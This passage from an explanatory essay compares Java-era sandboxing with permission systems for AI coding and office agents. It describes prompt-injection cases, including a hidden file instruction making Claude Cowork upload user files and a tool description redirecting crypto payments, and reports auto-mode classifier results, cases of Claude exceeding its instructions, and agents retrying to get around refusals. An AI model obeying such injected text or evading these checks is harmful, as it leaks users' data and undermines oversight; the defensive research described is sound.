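| Claude Code's sandbox | Operating system | It "is not a complete isolation boundary" |
| Codex in a development container | Container | Such containers "do not prevent every attack" |

Hugging Face and Node.js come closest to Microsoft's position, since neither promises that its restrictions will stop hostile code. The maintainer of vm2 still patches escapes, but researchers will find more, according to the project's instructions, which the security company Socket reproduces. Deno recommends adding an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine.

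Most of the warnings for Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, concern what users let into the sandbox or which hosts they allow, and would apply even if the operating system enforced every rule perfectly. OpenAI warns, for example, that a malicious project can steal whatever is inside a container, including the user's Codex credentials, if the user has switched off Codex's own sandbox there.

This difference favours enforcement by the operating system, but the evidence for it comes from the vendors' own accounts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for him to judge how far to trust them. He makes an exception for Anthropic's account of its own products, in which the company reports that the standard components it used, including seccomp and the hypervisor, were dependable, while a network filter it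 wrote itself failed.

### Thirty functions instead of a thousand methods

Code written by agents may be less likely to escape its limits than Java's record suggests, because Java had far more to protect. Over a thousand methods in its library had to check permissions, and the library served every kind of program. Ann's agent needs much less, so the editor's company could let the agent's programs call only thirty functions, such as `read_list(name)` and `save_list(name, words)`, and leave out everything else, including reflection. A reviewer could read all thirty and consider how they might combine, since they form only 435 pairs, compared with nearly half a million for a thousand functions.

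NCC Group, a security consultancy, recommends this kind of design for smolagents. In its view, generated Python should do little more than call tools, do calculations and handle text. If an agent needs a database or the internet, developers should write a specific tool with its own restrictions rather than just allow more imports.

A short list of functions isn't enough, though. The smolagents interpreter had one, and attackers escaped through modules and functions on it. A reviewer also has to check everything a program can reach from the results those functions return. If `read_list` returns one of the editor's own objects, the program may follow that object's references to others in the editor's memory, as Java exploits did with the library's internal classes. Returning only text prevents this because text contains no references to other objects.

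The design is therefore safest when the program and the editor exchange only plain data. They then no longer need to share a process, so the editor can run the program in a separate one with no access to files or the network, and carry out the thirty functions for it.

In 1997, the main argument against running untrusted code in a separate process was the time needed to cross between processes. That delay hardly matters here, because a short program makes few crossings and the user has already waited much longer for the model to write it. Stronger isolation now starts quickly too. For example, smolagents can run code remotely in Blaxel's virtual machines, which Hugging Face says wake from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds.

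Developers still need to be careful with data that comes back across the boundary. By default, the remote executors in smolagents return results as JSON, a text format for simple values. An optional older mode falls back on pickle, Python's serialization format, for other objects. Rebuilding a pickled object can run any code its author chose, so a hostile program in a container could use its result to attack the application outside. Java and .NET sandboxes failed in a similar way. Hugging Face advises developers to use pickle only if they fully trust the environment that ran the code.

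The confused deputy problem also remains after the move to a separate process, because `save_list` still runs with the editor's rights. Someone has to make sure every function that accepts a file name checks it properly. This is manageable with thirty functions, but no published test compares such a narrow design with Java's record.

### What an outer boundary cannot see

A container cannot separate two of an agent's tools that run inside it, just as it could not separate the editor from its plug-in. If one tool reads Ann's documents and another sends text to a translation server, any program in their shared container can do both. Claude Code has the same limitation when it divides a task among subagents, which are additional agents working for the main one, because they run in one process and share one sandbox configuration.

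The editor could put each tool in its own container, but the agent would still carry data between them. After reading the hostile sentence in the downloaded word list, the agent could fetch the tax return with the first tool and pass its text to the second for translation. The tax return would then leave the machine even though both containers enforced their limits correctly.

Stack inspection wouldn't prevent this either. The first tool has returned before the second starts, which is the gap Abadi and Fournet described. The hostile sentence also never appears on the stack, because it isn't code. Abadi and Fournet's alternative, in which a thread loses rights once untrusted code has run, fits agents better. An agent that had read a downloaded file would lose its network access until trusted code restored it. But most downloaded files are harmless, and the agent would lose access after reading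 those too, so it often couldn't finish its work.

Outer isolation has also failed in practice. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, upload a user's other files from inside its virtual machine to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers to function, and the filter could not distinguish the attacker's account from the user's.

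Anthropic fixed this by adding a second check inside the virtual machine, where a small proxy now passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the machine's own session token. Anthropic couldn't put the check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer's program. Java's designers had checked permissions inside the process for a similar reason, since only the runtime could identify the code making a request.

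Java's designers had to rely on the inner check alone, but Anthropic could also enforce limits from outside. Two of the six main mechanisms that isolate Cowork's virtual machine operate outside its operating system, and Anthropic expects them to keep working even if the agent gains full control inside the virtual machine.

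## Who writes and approves permissions for AI agents

Someone has to decide what an agent is allowed to do, whether the limits are in a runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Java left this to developers and administrators, and most of those who turned the Security Manager on granted their own code every permission. Permissions for agents are even harder to list in advance. The dictionary server did the same work every day, so a patient developer could eventually find all the permissions it needed. Ann's agent may merge word lists in the morning and book a train in the afternoon. It also has no developer who could write a policy for each job. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out, there is only a user, who describes the task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security.

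### Users who approve almost everything

Many tools ask the user instead of relying on a list. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently read those more closely.

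A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. A controlled test for Anthropic is better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the decline during a session is what Wallach and colleagues feared in 1997 that repeated security dialogs would cause.

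In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any use of an interpreter, with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those who had written a rule. A Python program can delete files or start other programs, so allowing an interpreter permits nearly as much as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts entirely.

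These settings are the closest modern equivalent of `AllPermission`. People chose each of them because one line stopped the interruptions to their work. The agent's user takes the greater risk, however. A Java developer usually granted `AllPermission` to code that he or a colleague had written, and could still restrict a plug-in in the same process. A user who skips the prompts gives full rights to programs that nobody has read, which the agent may write after reading a hostile file.

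A fixed outer limit reduces the number of permission decisions users have to make. When the operating system already confines commands to the project's directory and approved hosts, Claude Code needs the user's approval only for requests that go beyond those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

### A second model as the reviewer

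In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier model handles most approvals instead of the user, deciding whether to allow or block each action it checks. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reconsiders whatever the first blocked, using step-by-step reasoning.

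The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile text in a file doesn't reach the classifier directly. Auto mode also ignores rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, as if the Java runtime had ignored every `AllPermission` in a policy file.

In the test with 1,053 commands, auto mode blocked 89%. In an earlier evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to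 let it overwrite the project's history.

These are the vendor's own figures, and 52 cases are too few for a precise error rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises using the mode in an isolated environment. Auto mode avoids the problem Java had with listing permissions, but nobody can inspect its decisions in advance the way an administrator could inspect a policy file.

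### Summarising a folder and emailing the result

Other researchers have kept the written policy and changed who writes it. Suppose Ann tells her agent: "Summarise the reports in `/home/ann/reports` and email the result to Ben." The agent has tools to list a folder, read a file, look up a contact and send an email. A careful person might write the rules below, in a simplified form of the notation that Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed for such policies:

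```
allow list_folder  when path == "/home/ann/reports"
allow read_file    when path match "/home/ann/reports/.*"
allow send_email   when to == "ben@example.com"
```

The policy blocks every call that no rule allows. A model that has only Ann's request and the descriptions of the tools might draft this instead:

```
allow list_folder  when path == "/home/ann/reports"
allow read_file    when path match "/home/ann/reports/.*"
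allow find_contact when name == "Ben"
allow send_email
```

The model has remembered that the agent must look up Ben's address, which the first author forgot because he already knew it. But until the agent has done so, the model can't name the address in a rule, so it allows email to anyone. The two policies also differ when the folder contains something unexpected:

| Situation | Rules written by hand | Rules drafted by a model |
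|---|---|---|
| The agent needs Ben's address | Blocked, unless Ann's request includes it | Allowed |
| A hostile report asks for a copy to be sent to a stranger | Blocked | Allowed until a new draft names Ben's address |
| A report refers to figures in `/home/ann/shared/sales.txt` | Blocked, so the summary is incomplete | Blocked, but the model may propose a new rule |
| A hostile report says that the figures are in `/home/ann/taxes.pdf` | Blocked | Blocked, but the model may propose a new rule |
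| The folder also contains `salaries.txt`, which Ben shouldn't read | The agent may send him the contents | The agent may send him the contents |

Both policies also match `/home/ann/reports/../taxes.pdf`, so they are safe only if the file tool works out the real path before comparing it with the rule.

The last row of the table shows a limit that better drafting can't remove. The task requires both reading the folder and writing to Ben, and neither policy covers what the agent puts in the message. But if Ann had asked only for a summary, the agent would not have needed `send_email`, and granting it would only have created a way for data to leak. *SkillScope* (2026) calls this task-conditioned over-privilege, where the same action is legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

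### Policies that can shrink without approval

Progent updates its policy as the agent learns more. After each tool call, a model first decides whether the policy might need to change, without receiving the result of the call. If so, it then uses the result to draft a new policy. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions about the rules, compares the two versions. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only when

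A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

In the example, limiting `send_email` to Ben's address meets this condition. Adding `sales.txt` doesn't, so Progent requests approval. It requests approval for `taxes.pdf` in the same way, and Ann has to notice the difference between the two requests.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, office and travel tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data they read. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

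The protection in these results came from the drafting model, which mostly wrote narrow rules and ignored the hostile instructions. The solver's check blocked nothing, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The first draft alone, written before the agent had read any outside data, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness.

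Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Ann might read requests more carefully when they are rare, though nobody has tested this with ordinary users. Progent doesn't claim to stop attacks that use only the calls a task requires, such as one that sends Ben the salaries.

### Manifests for tool servers

Many agents reach files and online services through tool servers, small programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. These servers often run with all of the user's rights. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes a manifest for each server, similar to an Android app's permission list. It contains general entries such as `mcp.ac.filesystem.read` and `mcp.ac.network.client`. When the server starts, the user supplies the details, such as which directory or host, and a container enforces them.

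Unlike Ann's request, a tool server has source code that a model can read beforehand. The researchers had one model draft five manifests for each of 296 popular servers and a second model combine them. They sent 96 of the combined manifests to the servers' developers. Their headline figure of 80.9% accuracy counts only the manifests that developers accepted or rejected. The published percentages correspond to 17 accepted, 4 rejected, 4 still under discussion and 71 unanswered. In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the models produced exactly the same list for 28 of them.

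The container stopped all nine attacks that tried to reach files, programs or hosts outside the permissions, but it couldn't stop a server that stayed within them. In one case, the description of a harmless-looking clock tool included an instruction for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments to another account, and the payment tool was permitted to make payments. A tester gave the necessary consent in these experiments, so they don't show what happens when users approve too much. The researchers measured delay but not task completion. The container added up to about 400 milliseconds to server startup and less than a millisecond to later operations.

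For Ann's task, the manifests would limit the file server to her reports folder and let the mail server connect only to her email provider. But emails to Ben and to an attacker both go through that provider, so the container would allow both. The task would also need a rule like Progent's that restricts the recipient.

### Permissions in the types of agent code

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) return to capabilities in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* and check them before the code runs. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes its programs in Scala, which can run on Java's virtual machine. A program needs an object that represents a directory to read a file, and the compiler records in each value's type which of these objects the value can use. Pottier and colleagues put permissions into types in a similar way in 2001, but for stack inspection.

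The types also address the main objection to capabilities in 1997, that a program could pass them on. In TACIT, an agent's program receives a directory object for one block of code:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/home/ann/reports") { fs =>
  fs.access("june.txt").read()
}
```

If the block returned `fs`, or a function that uses it, the compiler would reject the program. TACIT still checks file names while the program runs, because the program may build a name that can't be known at compile time. The agent's code isn't allowed to use reflection or unchecked type casts, because either could hide a capability from the compiler.

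TACIT can also limit where data goes, which neither Progent's rules nor the manifests do. Suppose Ann marks her reports as confidential. The program then receives their text in a wrapper called `Classified`:

```scala
val report: Classified[String] = readClassified("june.txt")
val summary = chat("Summarise this report", report)  // still Classified
sendEmail("ben@example.com", summary)                // rejected
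```

Here `chat` passes the report to a separate, trusted model, and the summary stays in the wrapper. If the program prints the summary, Ann can read it on her screen, but the agent's model receives only asterisks. The program may process the wrapped text with functions that hold no capabilities, so they can't write it to a file or send it over the network. The last line fails because an ordinary email function accepts only plain text.

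The compiler has blocked what Ann asked for. To allow it, someone she trusts would have to add a function that is allowed to send confidential text to Ben. The function would keep the reports from strangers, but it could still send Ben the salaries.

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper with 131 trials per model, using both hidden instructions and direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper on, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked nothing in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them directly or posed as someone with authority. With the wrapper on, Claude completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks, considerably more than without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0%, slightly more than without it.

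Writing typed programs did little harm to the models' performance on ordinary tasks. Three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher on simulated customer service when they wrote typed programs than when they used normal tool calls. MiniMax resolved 41.7% of a set of programming problems, compared with 43.3% using normal tool calls. Results against CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data while a program runs, varied more. On AgentDojo's office tasks with OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% and CaMeL 81.4%. On travel tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% and CaMeL 1.4%.

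The guarantee depends on the compiler, the runtime, TACIT's own library and the trusted model. It no longer holds once the agent starts a program written in another language, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. People still have to decide which files are confidential and review the functions the agent may call.

### Whether a model can be trusted to draft the policy

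A Java developer needed days of trial and error, or a research tool, to find a program's permissions. Bühler and colleagues spent $99.25 on model fees to produce manifests for all 296 servers in two vocabularies, or about 17 cents per manifest. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for each task was impractical for people but is feasible for agents, because an agent's task arrives as text from which software can work out the permissions. A policy for one task also needs no maintenance once the task is over, which weakens Pressler's objection that developers have to review their policies after every update.

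Refusals also cause less disruption than they used to. When Java refused an operation the developer had overlooked, the program often failed in front of a customer. An agent can instead read the error and rewrite its code. In the customer service tests with TACIT, at most 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt, and one or two attempts were usually enough. But an agent can also keep trying to get around a justified refusal. Claude Code's auto mode therefore returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

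A policy that takes little effort to draft can still allow too much. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested rules that a model wrote in a single attempt from written requirements. It found that 62.5% of the policies meant to forbid something were incorrect, and that 60% of the policies meant to depend on who owned a record lacked that condition. A rule for "the assigned nurse", for example, could become a rule for every nurse. The paper used this simple method as a baseline for a better one, so the figures don't describe the best that models can do. Like the students' mistakes with policytool, these errors produce valid policies that still allow legitimate work, so nothing alerts the user.

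A good draft may also be impossible to enforce with the credentials an agent holds. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one common type of access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The paper also cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary rights more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to prefer the tool with fewer rights, which could reduce accidents but wouldn't restrict an agent that follows an attacker's instructions.

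The model that drafts the policy is most vulnerable to attack through the text it reads. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) contrasts Conseca, which derives policies from information designated as trusted, with DRIFT, which can revise its constraints while the agent works. A policy based only on Ann's request can't include `sales.txt`, because she didn't mention it. A policy that takes account of the reports can include it, but then whoever writes a hostile report can also influence the policy.

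Even the user's request may be hostile. Progent assumes it is benign, but in Anthropic's exercise the employee's own prompt contained the instruction to upload credentials. A model that derived permissions from that prompt could have allowed the upload as a necessary part of the task. Progent's check wouldn't have helped, because it only compares each new policy with the one in force, and the first policy would already have allowed the attack.

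Progent partly addresses this with general rules that people write by hand and that take priority over every draft. The rules can forbid as well as allow, so the editor's company could forbid the agent to read `/home/ann/taxes.pdf` or to email anyone outside Ann's contacts, whatever the task. A list of prohibitions can be short because it doesn't have to include everything the agent needs. But it wouldn't protect `salaries.txt` from Ben unless someone had thought of that file beforehand.
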